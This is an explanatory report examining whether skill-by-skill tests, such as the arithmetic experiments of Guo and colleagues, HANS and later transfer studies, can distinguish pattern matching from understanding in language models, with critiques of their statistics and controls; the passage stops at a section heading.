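# Can controlled, skill-by-skill tests tell pattern matching from understanding in language models?

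## What it would take to tell pattern matching from understanding

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by continuing the text. These models now correctly answer many questions that people need some understanding to answer, but researchers disagree about how they do it. A model may have learned the skill a question requires, or its answer may depend on the question's wording, layout or similarity to training examples. One way to find out is to write artificial test questions, label each by the skill it requires, and vary the wording and layout while keeping the skill the same.

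*Learning Beyond Pattern Matching?* (Guo, Didolkar and colleagues, 2024) presents one subtraction problem in four formats: a question (what is 190 − 8?), an instruction (subtract 8 from 190), symbols (A = 190, B = 8, A − B = ?) and a story about Amy, who makes 190 dollars, has 8 dollars of costs and needs to work out her net profit. Guo and colleagues call the skill a question requires its deep structure, and the format it is presented in its surface structure.

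If a model gets the symbolic version right, we learn very little about how it did so, because three explanations fit. The model may have seen this very sum in training and reproduced the answer, which is memorisation. It may have answered based on the question's resemblance to others it has seen, which is pattern matching (a later section gives a formal definition). Or it may have learned a rule that gives right answers across changes of wording, numbers and context, which is abstraction. Although the story contains no minus sign, it does contain the word "spends", and a model could learn that this word usually goes with a smaller number. A feature like this, which predicts the answer without the skill, is a surface cue. Even getting all four versions right doesn't show which explanation is correct, because a model with four separate habits, one per format, would score the same as a model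 with one rule.

### Three readings of "understanding"

"Understanding" has no agreed definition, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language researchers on whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense; 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided.

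Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the sceptics' best-known criticism in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together sequences of words by their probabilities "without any reference to meaning". They held that such models pass language tests without understanding, and that carefully removing spurious cues from the test data shows this.

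Part of that charge rests on models learning only from text, by predicting the next word. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple objective can produce complicated ways of meeting it, just as evolution, which rewards little beyond survival and reproduction, produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The reply seems right, but it shows only that sophisticated processing is possible. The claim about spurious cues, by contrast, concerns particular models on particular tests, so experiments can check it.

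Experimenters use "understanding" in roughly three ways, and the same model can pass on one reading and fail on another.

On the most common reading, a model understands subtraction if it subtracts reliably, whatever the wording, numbers or story. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, call such accounts ability-based because they equate understanding with the performance itself. It is hard to infer a general ability from a finite list of right answers, because someone has to decide which further cases the ability should cover.

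Guo and colleagues also interpret understanding in terms of learning: a model understands a subject to the degree that it adapts quickly when it sees relevant new material. If it understands subtraction, a few worked subtractions should help it subtract more than examples that merely look similar. But a reliable model may improve little, because one that already gets nearly every subtraction right has almost no room to improve. A small gain from examples is therefore weak evidence about how well such a model understands subtraction.

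The remaining reading defines understanding by what is inside the model. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that a system understands something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the thing modelled, and supports reliable prediction. He thinks current systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reserve the highest grade, "principled understanding", for a model that stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact internal circuit that connects them. Their leading example is grokking, in which a model seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts getting unseen ones right. Its internal complexity typically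 falls as this happens.

Chen and colleagues use two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time to show how different readings of "understanding" can conflict. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction, which affects the measurements. Someone who equates understanding with the test score must therefore prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who cares about the internal process will prefer EQUATION. But if we ask about a time that isn't in the table, LOOK-UP fails and EQUATION still gives a good answer, so performance alone can then distinguish them.

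Beckmann and Queloz argue that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with crude shortcuts inside a single model. If so, whether a model understands or matches patterns may differ between addition and long division.

Some philosophers ask for more than this. Cheryl Chen, interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), holds that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way ChatGPT is not. Even a well-designed arithmetic test can't show whether a model meets that requirement.

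### Deep and surface structure in human learning

Education researchers distinguished deep from surface learning well before anyone applied the distinction to language models. The classic experiment is reported in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981). Chi, Feltovich and Glaser took 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook and typed each on a card. They asked eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to group the problems, without using pencil and paper, by how they would solve them.

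Experts and novices made about the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, and both reproduced their piles when asked to sort again. Experts were slower at first, taking 45 seconds a problem against 30 for novices. But novices grouped problems that looked alike, putting a merry-go-round with a rotating disk, and one block on an inclined plane with another. Experts grouped problems that could be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. Chi and colleagues defined surface structure as the objects, physics terms and physical arrangement in a problem, and deep structure as the physics law that applies to it.

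Textbook problems do not cleanly separate objects from laws, so Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new ones that roughly crossed the two. One pair was identical except for the question at the end. They also included two problems that were described in terms of energy but required conservation of momentum, and a novice put both under "Conservation of Energy". A physics professor's sorting departed from the intended laws on one problem, and a graduate student's on four. The evidence is thin, since the results are described one sorter at a time and the professor had already spent considerable time working out how to solve the problems. The design is still the one that matters for testing machines, because when objects and laws vary separately, someone who sorts by objects must produce different piles from someone who sorts by laws.

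Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, describes many follow-ups to the study, and not all of them found the same clean contrast. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mostly on deep structure but that surface similarity still clearly hurt their judgements. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave sorting tasks to three introductory classes, using some of the 1981 problems, and reported findings that contrast with the original. Complete indifference to surface features would therefore be too strict a standard for understanding, because human experts don't meet it.

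### Clever Hans and HANS

Clever Hans was a horse in the early twentieth century that could supposedly do arithmetic. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* recounts that he got the right answers by responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language, not by calculating. Machine-learning researchers call the equivalent in their systems shortcut learning, where a system relies on a correlation that happens to hold in the data instead of doing the task.

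*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test for pattern matching called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge." A system could get this right by understanding the grammar, or by answering "entails" whenever every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", a system using that shortcut will still answer "entails", which is now wrong.

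McCoy and colleagues tested that shortcut and two narrower ones. One narrower shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced." The other is to assume that a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit within it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept." They had trained the models on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which 2,158 examples supported the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradicted it, so there was good reason to expect the models to learn these shortcuts.

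They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, half where the shortcut gives the right answer and half where it gives the wrong one. All four models they tested had done well on MNLI's own test questions; BERT, the strongest and an early predecessor of today's language models, scored 84%. On HANS, the models were almost always right where the shortcut worked, but mostly scored under 10% where it failed. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the models must have been following some consistent rule, and the shortcut is the obvious candidate.

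The HANS questions are not trivial for people, since online workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. But the workers did about equally well when the right answer was "entails" (75%) and when it wasn't (77%), so the shortcut probably didn't cause their mistakes.

Most of the failures went away when McCoy and colleagues retrained the models with another 30,000 HANS-like pairs, equal to about 8% of the original training set. The original failures therefore don't show that BERT was incapable of the task. McCoy and colleagues suspect that BERT already had the relevant grammar but that MNLI's examples didn't show how to apply it. When they left some sentence types out of the retraining, though, BERT handled some of those well and scored 0% on others. These results are for small models from 2019 and don't establish what current models can do.

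### Different predicted scores

The reasoning behind HANS applies to the rest of this report. A result can distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different scores. A model that uses grammar and one that uses the shortcut would give the same answer on the sentence about the actor who paid the judge, so a thousand correct answers on sentences like it would not help us tell which method a model uses. The two methods lead to different answers on the swapped sentence, so a single batch of questions like that one is informative.

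We can also apply the rule by asking questions that have no good answer. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, asks what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, is "it" the tree or the roof? A model might pick the roof because it knows about the world, or because text mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes how Elazar and colleagues gave a model called RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the sentences. A model using only common sense would have to guess on these, and would score 50% or less. RoBERTa got at least 60%, so surface cues must have been helping. Those cues may not explain all of its score on the real test, which had reached more than 80% in some cases.

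A model that has already seen a test could score well on it through memorisation or abstraction, so a high score doesn't show which it used. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. Ananya reports that OpenAI acknowledged parts of two well-known benchmarks were in GPT-4's training data, and developers keep much of their training data private, so outsiders often can't check. The usual remedy is to write new questions. In one study that Keller and Eisenmann describe, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories to test whether models can track a character's false belief. New questions make memorisation an unlikely explanation for a high score, but they do much less to rule out pattern matching, since a new question can closely resemble an old one.

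Experimenters can also control which examples a model is given just before the test. For in-context learning, they put worked examples in the prompt (the text the model receives) without changing the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For fine-tuning, they train the model further, which changes its parameters. Fine-tuning on questions paired with answers is called instruction-tuning. With either method, experimenters can choose examples that share the test question's skill, its format, or neither.

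To see where such examples help, the experimenter needs a skill-stratified test set, which labels each question by skill so that each skill can be scored separately. The labels matter even before anyone adds examples. Code Llama 7B, a small programming model that Guo and colleagues tested, got 87% of additions right but only 19% of multiplications, and an average would hide that difference. With the labels in place, the experimenter can use the four versions of 190 − 8 to test whether a model follows the format or the skill. In one trial, the model sees several subtractions told as stories before it has to solve A − B in symbols. In another, it sees several additions in symbols before the same question. The additions should help more if the model is following the format, and the subtractions should help more if it is following the skill.

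## An experiment that varied the skill and the format of arithmetic problems separately

Guo and colleagues ran both kinds of trial in May 2024. Besides Code Llama 7B, they used Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics, and Mistral 7B, a general-purpose one. All three have about seven billion parameters, which was small even then, so their scores shouldn't be taken as a guide to current models. The experiment is still worth examining closely because it separates skill from format more cleanly than most later work, and its appendix gives enough numbers to check the conclusions.

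Guo and colleagues concluded that models given worked examples in the prompt respond to the skill in those examples, not just the format. They also concluded that fine-tuning on one skill improves the other skills about as much, which suggested to them that the fine-tuned models were learning only the format of the questions. Their results partly support the claim about prompts but give much less support to the claim about fine-tuning, mainly because of how Guo and colleagues measured its effect.

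### The test questions

The main test set pairs each of four skills (addition, subtraction, multiplication and division) with each of the four formats of the 190 − 8 example, for sixteen combinations. Another set uses only the plain question format and adds harder skills. "Order of operations" questions look like (33/33) ∗ 64, and "complex" questions mix all four operations, as in 28 ∗ (49 + (58 − 52)) + 134 + ((126/21) + 106). This set also includes questions whose "correct" answers are random integers. No skill helps with those, and all the models scored about 1% on them.

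Accuracy again differed greatly between the labeled skills. Llemma got 98% of additions and 94% of subtractions right, but only 44% of multiplications and 21% of each of the harder types.

Arithmetic is a narrow subject, so Guo and colleagues also assembled KhanSkill from the open-source exercises of Khan Academy, an educational website. It covers 93 skills, from dividing fractions to the chain rule in calculus, with 20 questions for each. People writing exercises for students defined the skills, so they don't depend on the researchers' own idea of a skill. The dataset uses 1,240 questions as examples and 620 for testing, or fewer than seven test questions per skill. Llemma answered 31% of the test questions correctly, Mistral 28% and Code Llama 15%. Guo and colleagues later found that KhanSkill overlaps with AMPS, an older public collection of practice problems for training models, so the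 models may have been trained on some of its questions.

### Eight examples in the prompt

Every prompt contained eight solved examples followed by a test question. In the baseline condition, Guo and colleagues drew the eight examples at random from the training questions. In the other conditions, the examples all required the same skill as the test question or all had the same format. Each result is the change in accuracy from the baseline, with 0.01 equal to one percentage point.

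They also tested each skill after examples of every other skill. The results form a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each skill tested and a column for each skill shown in the examples. The diagonal contains the cases where the two match. Llemma's accuracy on subtraction rose by 0.055 after eight subtraction examples but fell by 0.15 after eight addition examples. The last column of the table below averages the twelve cells in which the examples used one of the other three arithmetic skills.

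| Model | Same skill | Same format | Different skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.008 | −0.071 | −0.078 |
| Llemma 7B | 0.022 | −0.026 | −0.062 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.037 | −0.053 |

Guo and colleagues compared the same-skill and same-format columns. They described Code Llama and Llemma as doing much better with examples of the right skill than with examples of the right format, and took this as a sign of some understanding. Mistral, the most accurate of the three, did better with examples of the right format.

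For Code Llama, the gap between the two columns is 0.079, nearly all of it because same-format examples made the model do worse. Same-skill examples improved its score by less than one percentage point. Eight random examples usually include several formats, so a model that simply matched formats should have done better when all eight had the right one. Two of the three models did worse, which is evidence against the crudest kind of format matching, but not evidence that either model learned much from seeing the right skill.

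The gains are also about the size we would expect from chance. Guo and colleagues report testing 100 questions per skill, so an average over four skills covers 400 questions. At an accuracy near 0.8, the standard error (the typical variation due to which questions happen to be in the test) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02. The standard error of a difference between two prompts may be a little smaller, because both are tested on the same questions. If a tenth of the answers switched between right and wrong, it would be about 0.016. With either figure, Code Llama's gain of 0.008 is indistinguishable from zero, and the gains of 0.022 and 0.024 are not much stronger evidence of a real improvement. The loss of 0.071 is harder to attribute to chance. Guo and colleagues report no error margins. They sampled ten answers to each question, which reduces the variation from randomness in a model's answers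 but not the variation from the choice of questions.

The evidence that Mistral gains more from examples in the same format than from examples of the same skill is even weaker. Its same-format average depends on a gain of 0.14 on questions phrased as instructions, and the average gain across the other three formats is close to zero. Its same-skill average likewise depends on a gain of 0.14 on subtractions. On divisions, Mistral did worse after eight division examples than after eight random ones.

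Comparing same-skill with different-skill examples gives more consistent results, with same-skill examples ahead by about 0.08 in all three models. Guo and colleagues also compared targeted skills (those the test question needs) with "off-diagonal" ones on the single-format questions and KhanSkill, replacing Mistral with the larger Mixtral 8x7B. They again found a clear advantage for the targeted skill. This is the paper's best evidence that the models' answers depend on which skill the examples contain.

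Whether it shows understanding is another matter. After eight subtractions, Code Llama's accuracy on additions fell by 0.24. One obvious explanation is that the model sometimes carried on subtracting, because that was what the prompt had been doing. If so, the examples help on subtraction for the same reason that they hurt on addition, and the model is partly copying an operation from the prompt instead of reading it off the question. Someone who understood both operations would not be thrown by eight irrelevant subtractions. The wrong answers could settle this: if the model answered "41 + 55" with −14, it was subtracting. Guo and colleagues report only how often the answers were right. (Later experiments build whole tests around distractor skills of this kind.)

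### How the NTKEval score works

Fine-tuning on one skill can change a model so slightly that counting right answers misses the effect. Guo and colleagues counted Code Llama's right answers on 14 questions, sampling 200 answers to each. Accuracy appeared to change in only one of the 49 combinations of training skill and test skill. With 5,000 answers per question, small changes appeared in many more. Sampling that many answers takes a lot of computation, so they devised NTKEval, a score that needs less.

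The name comes from the neural tangent kernel, a quantity from the theory of neural networks. It measures how much a tiny training step on one example, *x*′, changes the network's output on another, *x*. If *f* is the output and ∇*f* lists how *f* would respond to a small change in each parameter, the kernel is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′).

It is large when the parameter changes that raise the output on one example also raise the output on the other. Guo and colleagues use this idea without the formula. Their output is the probability of a correct answer, and they replace the tiny step with a full round of fine-tuning on 2,000 questions that share a skill.

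The score compares a new model, fine-tuned on the skill, with an old one. The old model is not the original download. It is a copy that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on questions in the same format with random integers from 1 to 1,000 as answers. They did this to reduce differences peculiar to each model. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The old model answers each test question many times.
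2. Each answer *c* gets a mark *s*(*c*), which is +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. For each of these answers, the experimenter computes the probability *p*₀(*c*) that the old model gives it and the probability *p*₁(*c*) that the new model gives it.
4. The score is the average of (*p*₁(*c*)/*p*₀(*c*) − 1) × *s*(*c*) over all the answers.

This method, called importance sampling, draws samples from one distribution and reweights them by the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ to represent another, so the new model never has to generate answers. The score rises when a right answer becomes more probable or a wrong answer becomes less probable.

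Guo and colleagues present the result as the change in the probability of a correct answer, but its expected value is twice that. The old model produces each answer *c* with probability *p*₀(*c*), so the expected score is

Σ *p*₀(*c*) (*p*₁(*c*)/*p*₀(*c*) − 1) *s*(*c*) = Σ *p*₁(*c*) *s*(*c*) − Σ *p*₀(*c*) *s*(*c*).

Let *P*₁ be the new model's total probability of answering correctly, and *P*₀ the old model's. The new model's right answers add *P*₁ to the first sum and its wrong answers subtract 1 − *P*₁, so the first sum is 2*P*₁ − 1. The old model's sum is likewise 2*P*₀ − 1, and the difference is 2(*P*₁ − *P*₀).

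For example, suppose training raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.8. Right answers become a third more probable on average, and wrong ones half as probable. The expected score is 0.6 × ⅓ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.4, twice the real gain of 0.2. This doubling doesn't distort comparisons between training skills, since it affects them all equally. But a reported score of 0.29 means a gain of only about 15 percentage points, and no true score can be below −2 or above 2.

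A more serious problem is that all the samples come from the old model. Suppose the old model always gets a certain multiplication wrong, and the new model gets it right 80% of the time. The score should be 1.6, but the right answer never appears among the samples, so the calculation counts only the 80% of probability that the old wrong answers lost, and gives 0.8. It would also give 0.8 if the new model had moved that probability to a different wrong answer.

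One of the paper's checks seems to show this happening. For two subtraction questions, Guo and colleagues counted Mistral's real answers and found that accuracy fell by 0.5 after training on any of the real skills, including subtraction. The expected NTKEval score for such a fall is −1, but the actual score was −0.5. We would get this score if the old model always answered one of the two questions correctly and the new model always gave a wrong answer that the old model never produced.

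### What fine-tuning changed

The table below gives the NTKEval scores, with the last column again averaging the twelve cells for the other three arithmetic skills.

| Model | Same skill | Same format | Different skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llemma 7B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.75 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

Guo and colleagues saw little or no advantage for the same skill over the same format here, and inferred that the models lack understanding. The two columns are indeed close for Code Llama and Llemma. Mistral's same-skill average of −0.75 is negative because of a single cell. After training on multiplication, Mistral scored −3.959 on multiplication, which is below the lowest possible true value of −2. A few sampled answers with enormous probability ratios can produce such an estimate. Without this cell, Mistral's same-skill average is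 about 0.32. Its same-format average also includes one bad cell, for word problems, and is also about 0.32 without it.

The −3.959 may well mean that training on multiplication made Mistral worse at it, because a score can only go below −2 if some wrong answers became much more probable. The drop on the subtraction question, which Guo and colleagues confirmed by counting, shows that their training could make the model worse at something it had been able to do. But even if Mistral did get worse at multiplication, we still wouldn't know whether it had understood multiplication beforehand.

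Guo and colleagues used the single-format questions to support their claim that fine-tuning helps all skills about equally. The matrix for the four-format questions shows unequal gains. Code Llama gained 0.25 on the skill it trained on and almost nothing on the others, while Llemma gained 0.29 on the trained skill and 0.18 on the others. This matrix is weak evidence, though, because it contains an impossible value.

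Equal improvement across skills is hard to interpret because the baseline model was trained on random integers as answers. If that training made it worse at arithmetic, a model trained on any real arithmetic would look better by comparison on every skill. The shared gain could then come from damage to the baseline rather than from a shared format. Also comparing the new models with the original model, before any of this training, would have shown how much of the gain came from that damage.

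### Later experiments with examples in the prompt

Nobody seems to have rerun the same crossed design on the strongest current models, but several groups have repeated parts of it.

Some of the same researchers had already tried skill-matched examples on GPT-4. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 sort the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, into 117 skills. GPT-4 then solved 53.9% of the test problems when given examples of the same skill and 50.3% when given examples from the same broad topic, such as algebra. But problems that share a narrow skill also tend to share vocabulary, and the experiment didn't vary the two separately.

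*AdaptMI* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed, random and same-skill examples on five small models from 2024, and same-skill examples no longer had an advantage on average. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, scored 74.7% on MATH with fixed examples and 74.4% with either of the other two kinds. The averages combine opposite effects, however. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, same-skill examples raised accuracy on hard questions from 21.9% with random examples to 31.2%, but lowered it on easy ones from 80.1% to 71.8%. In one case, a question called for trying out a few small numbers, but after examples about solving equations, the model set up equations and failed. Something similar may have happened to Code Llama after eight subtractions, with the examples making the model more likely to use the method they demonstrate, whether or not the question needs it.

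Examples often don't help stronger models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that prompts with eight examples, chosen by various retrieval methods, mostly did no better than prompts with none, and that the examples mainly made the model lay out its answer in the expected form.

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, came closer to separating appearance from structure. They gave DeepSeek-v4-flash 210 competition problems under three conditions: alone, with a problem that looked similar but needed different mathematics, and with a problem that looked different but had the same structure, along with its solution. Accuracy was 67% to 70% in every condition. The solved problem with the same structure turned 10 wrong answers into right ones and 13 right answers into wrong ones.

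Most of the model's failures came from running out of space before it finished. On the 127 problems that it finished in all three conditions, it scored at least 97.6% in each condition, so the right example could barely improve its score. The results therefore do not show that the model ignores structure, and Rashid and Kellis draw the same conclusion. Anyone who repeats the 2024 design on a current model will face the same difficulty, because four-function arithmetic will be far too easy.

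In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) added another kind of example, which teaches a prerequisite of the test question, such as addition for a multiplication question. They gave models three examples with each of about 1,400 school questions. Examples that shared the question's skill or resembled its text helped most, while prerequisite examples often helped no more than random ones. Qwen3-80B, the most accurate model they tested, gained half a percentage point from prerequisite examples, which could be due to chance in a test of that size.

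The results don't establish Cui and colleagues' inference that models benefit from matching patterns in the prompt and not from activating relevant knowledge. Same-skill examples were among the most helpful, as we would expect if the skill mattered. Because these are natural school questions, those that share a skill often look alike too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shared skill from that of similar appearance. A model that can already add also has little to gain from examples of addition. The labels also add noise, since GPT-4.1-mini assigned them and a manual check of 400 questions found about 79% correct.

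None of these experiments varies presentation in the way the four versions of 190 − 8 do. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) combines different arithmetic operations with different ways of writing the numbers, but it measures accuracy, not learning from examples. It estimates by regression that every non-standard way of writing the numbers reduced the odds of a right answer to between about 10% and 37% of the odds for the standard one, even though the arithmetic was the same.

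### Later experiments with fine-tuning

Evidence on fine-tuning has become much stronger since 2024, and it points in two directions.

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) keeps the skill fixed but replaces the digits with other symbols. Fine-tuning on ordinary sums greatly improved accuracy on them, but the improvement typically didn't carry over to the new symbols. The gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it answers to copy, carried over somewhat better. These results fit the suspicion that fine-tuning on bare arithmetic teaches something tied to the form of the questions.

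Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They paired each of two topics, probability and combinatorics, with each of two solution methods. The methods were invariant reasoning, which means finding a quantity that stays the same throughout a process, and double counting, which means counting the same collection in two ways and setting the results equal.

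Suppose the test consists of probability problems that call for an invariant. One copy of the model trains on combinatorics problems with invariant solutions, which share only the method with the test. Another copy trains on probability problems with double-counting solutions, which share only the topic. Goudarzi and colleagues used each of the four combinations of topic and method as the test in turn. Every training set therefore serves once as the same-method set and once as the same-topic set, so a better-written set can't bias the overall average.

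They ran this experiment three times on each of five models with between four and eight billion parameters, using 450 worked solutions per training set and 500 test problems. Training on the same method beat training on the same topic in all five models, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and every model's 95% confidence interval excluded zero. They repeated the experiment with number theory and geometry as the topics. The methods were the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two) and complement reasoning (work out the cases you don't want and subtract them). Training on the same method had an average advantage of 14.3 points.

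Textual similarity can't explain the advantage of the same-method problems, because the same-topic problems were closer to the test problems on both measures of it. This check, the rotation and the error margins all improve on the 2024 experiment.

But Goudarzi and colleagues compared only the problem statements, and the models also trained on worked solutions. Pigeonhole solutions tend to follow a stock pattern of identifying the boxes, counting them and adding one. The results by method fit the idea that a reusable template matters. Across the five models, the advantage averaged about 25 points when the test problems needed the pigeonhole principle and under 4 when they needed complement reasoning. The pigeonhole training sets may also have been better overall, an effect that the rotation removes only from the combined average. Still, a template that works in both geometry and number theory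 is more general than a habit tied to one topic. Whether it counts as abstraction depends on how widely it applies, which could be tested with problems that need the same principle but a different form of solution.

These results don't contradict those of Guo and colleagues as directly as they seem to. One experiment compared skill with topic, and the other compared skill with presentation format. The training material also differs, since the 2024 arithmetic examples give only a number as the answer, while the 2026 ones spell out the method step by step. A model can hardly learn a method from bare answers unless it works the method out for itself. This difference alone might explain why the method carried over in one case and apparently not in the other.

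### EngramBench and transfer between software projects

The same question arises for agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Some agents keep written notes on what they learned from one project and consult them in the next. If the projects are alike, an agent can score well by copying old code. In *EngramBench*, Tan, Gu and colleagues (2026) try to rule this out through "capability overlap without solution overlap", meaning that earlier and later projects should need the same engineering skills but share no code that an agent could reuse.

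The benchmark has 30 learning projects in six areas of business and 13 new projects for testing. In one learning project, a job queue recovered only 572 of 2,000 tasks whose workers had stopped responding, until the agent repaired it. One of the test projects, CapacityLease, is a booking system that also has to recover abandoned tasks, but with different rules and a different interface. Tan and colleagues condensed the records of the learning projects into a bank of 20 written skills and then froze it. During the test, the agent could read the bank but not the old code. Hidden tests checked the agent's work, in some cases by killing a program halfway through a job.

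Runs take hours, so Tan and colleagues tested only four of the 13 projects. They ran GPT-5.5 three times on each project under each of four conditions, for a total of 48 runs.

| Skills available | Hidden test cases passed | Average coding time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.6% | 189 minutes |
| 20 skills from the full records | 51.3% | 84 minutes |
| 20 skills from records with 70% of the text removed | 52.6% | 92 minutes |
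| 3 basic interface skills | 48.4% | at least 191 minutes |

The full bank raised the pass rate by 4.6 points, and about five-sixths of that gain came from one project, EscrowGuard, a system for holding and releasing payments. On CapacityLease, the pass rate fell slightly despite the project's similarity to the job queue. Tan and colleagues also tested thinned records, from which they had deliberately removed key records of building, debugging and checking, and the resulting skills did at least as well. That result fits poorly with the idea that the agent was applying specific lessons from past work. They take it to mean that the quality of the lessons matters more than the volume of history. It might equally mean that the model that wrote the skills supplied much of the content from its own general knowledge of software.

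The saving in time is much larger than the gain in correctness, and it disappeared when only the three basic skills remained. But that condition made the bank of skills far shorter as well as less relevant. Tan and colleagues also designed it after seeing earlier results, and they call it exploratory. The experiment had no bank of 20 equally detailed skills for unrelated work, which would be the counterpart of giving Code Llama eight subtractions before an addition. Without one, we can't tell whether the agent worked faster because it had the right skills or because it had a long and orderly set of instructions.

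## Distractor skills as a control

Many claims about skills need a control like the one missing from the EngramBench experiment. A distractor skill is a related skill that the experimenter shows or offers to the model even though the test question does not require it. If the distractor raises the score about as much as the targeted skill does, the improvement came from something other than the targeted skill.

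Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 60% of subtractions right with no examples and 75% after eight worked subtractions. The examples seem to have taught it something about subtraction worth 15 points. But suppose it also gets 73% after eight worked additions in the same format. Then 13 of the 15 points have nothing to do with subtraction in particular, and the skill-specific gain is 2 points:

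75 − 60 = (73 − 60) + (75 − 73) = 13 + 2.

A 2-point gain is also much harder to detect. If a tenth of the model's answers switch between right and wrong when the examples change, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.1/*n*) for *n* questions. A 2-point gain is twice its standard error only with about 1,000 questions or more. A hundred questions would be enough to detect the 15-point gain, but a researcher who relied on that gain would draw the wrong conclusion.

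Worked additions can help a model with subtraction because examples convey more than the skill. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 labelled examples in the prompt for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points, so most of the benefit of having examples remained. Other changes usually had a larger effect. Using random English words as labels lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly, and replacing the texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. The examples apparently helped by showing the possible answers, the kind of text and the layout. The study tested models up to GPT-3 on choosing from short lists of answers, so the figures may not apply to arithmetic or to current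 models.

*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives a simple example of the same effect. The small model Llama-3.1-8B tended to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's main language being Russian came first, the model's top answers included "Spanish". The paper describes such context as distracting but beneficial, since the sentence contains nothing about Argentina and only hints that the question is about literal languages.

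Distractor examples can also lower a model's score, so the gap between targeted and distractor examples can overstate how much the targeted ones help. If the imaginary model had scored 50% after the additions, the gap would be 25 points, but 10 of those points would come from the additions lowering its score. The gap alone shows that the score depends on which skill the examples show, not that the right skill helps. An experimenter therefore also needs a neutral score, from a prompt with no examples or with a random mixture. Guo and colleagues used a random mixture as the baseline when they compared targeted with off-diagonal skills.

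### What the distractor has to match

Ideally, the additions would match the subtractions in everything except the operation. They should have the same format and similar length, because long worked solutions lead a model to write out more steps, which can raise its accuracy whatever the steps are about. If the subtractions use three-digit numbers and the additions use one-digit numbers, the two sets also differ in difficulty.

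A difference in the range of answers is easier to overlook. In Guo and colleagues' questions, 450 − 597 gives −147, while sums like 41 + 55 give positive numbers. Eight subtraction examples may therefore show a model that negative answers are allowed, while eight such additions would not. That hint could explain some of the advantage of seeing the right operation. A test can control for this by including additions with negative numbers or by using only subtractions with positive answers.

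A similar skill is a stricter control than an unrelated one. If subtractions helped more than naming capital cities, the reason might be that they contain digits or get the model doing arithmetic of any kind. Additions share both features, so an advantage over additions is better evidence that subtraction itself matters.

A distractor skill can be too similar to the targeted skill, though. Long division involves subtracting, so if the target is subtraction, examples of long division would partly demonstrate it, and the comparison would understate the effect of the subtraction examples. Using one related and one unrelated distractor helps. If the model does better with the related one, the difference measures the effect of what that skill shares with the target, including both real components and appearance.

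### Irrelevant facts in the question

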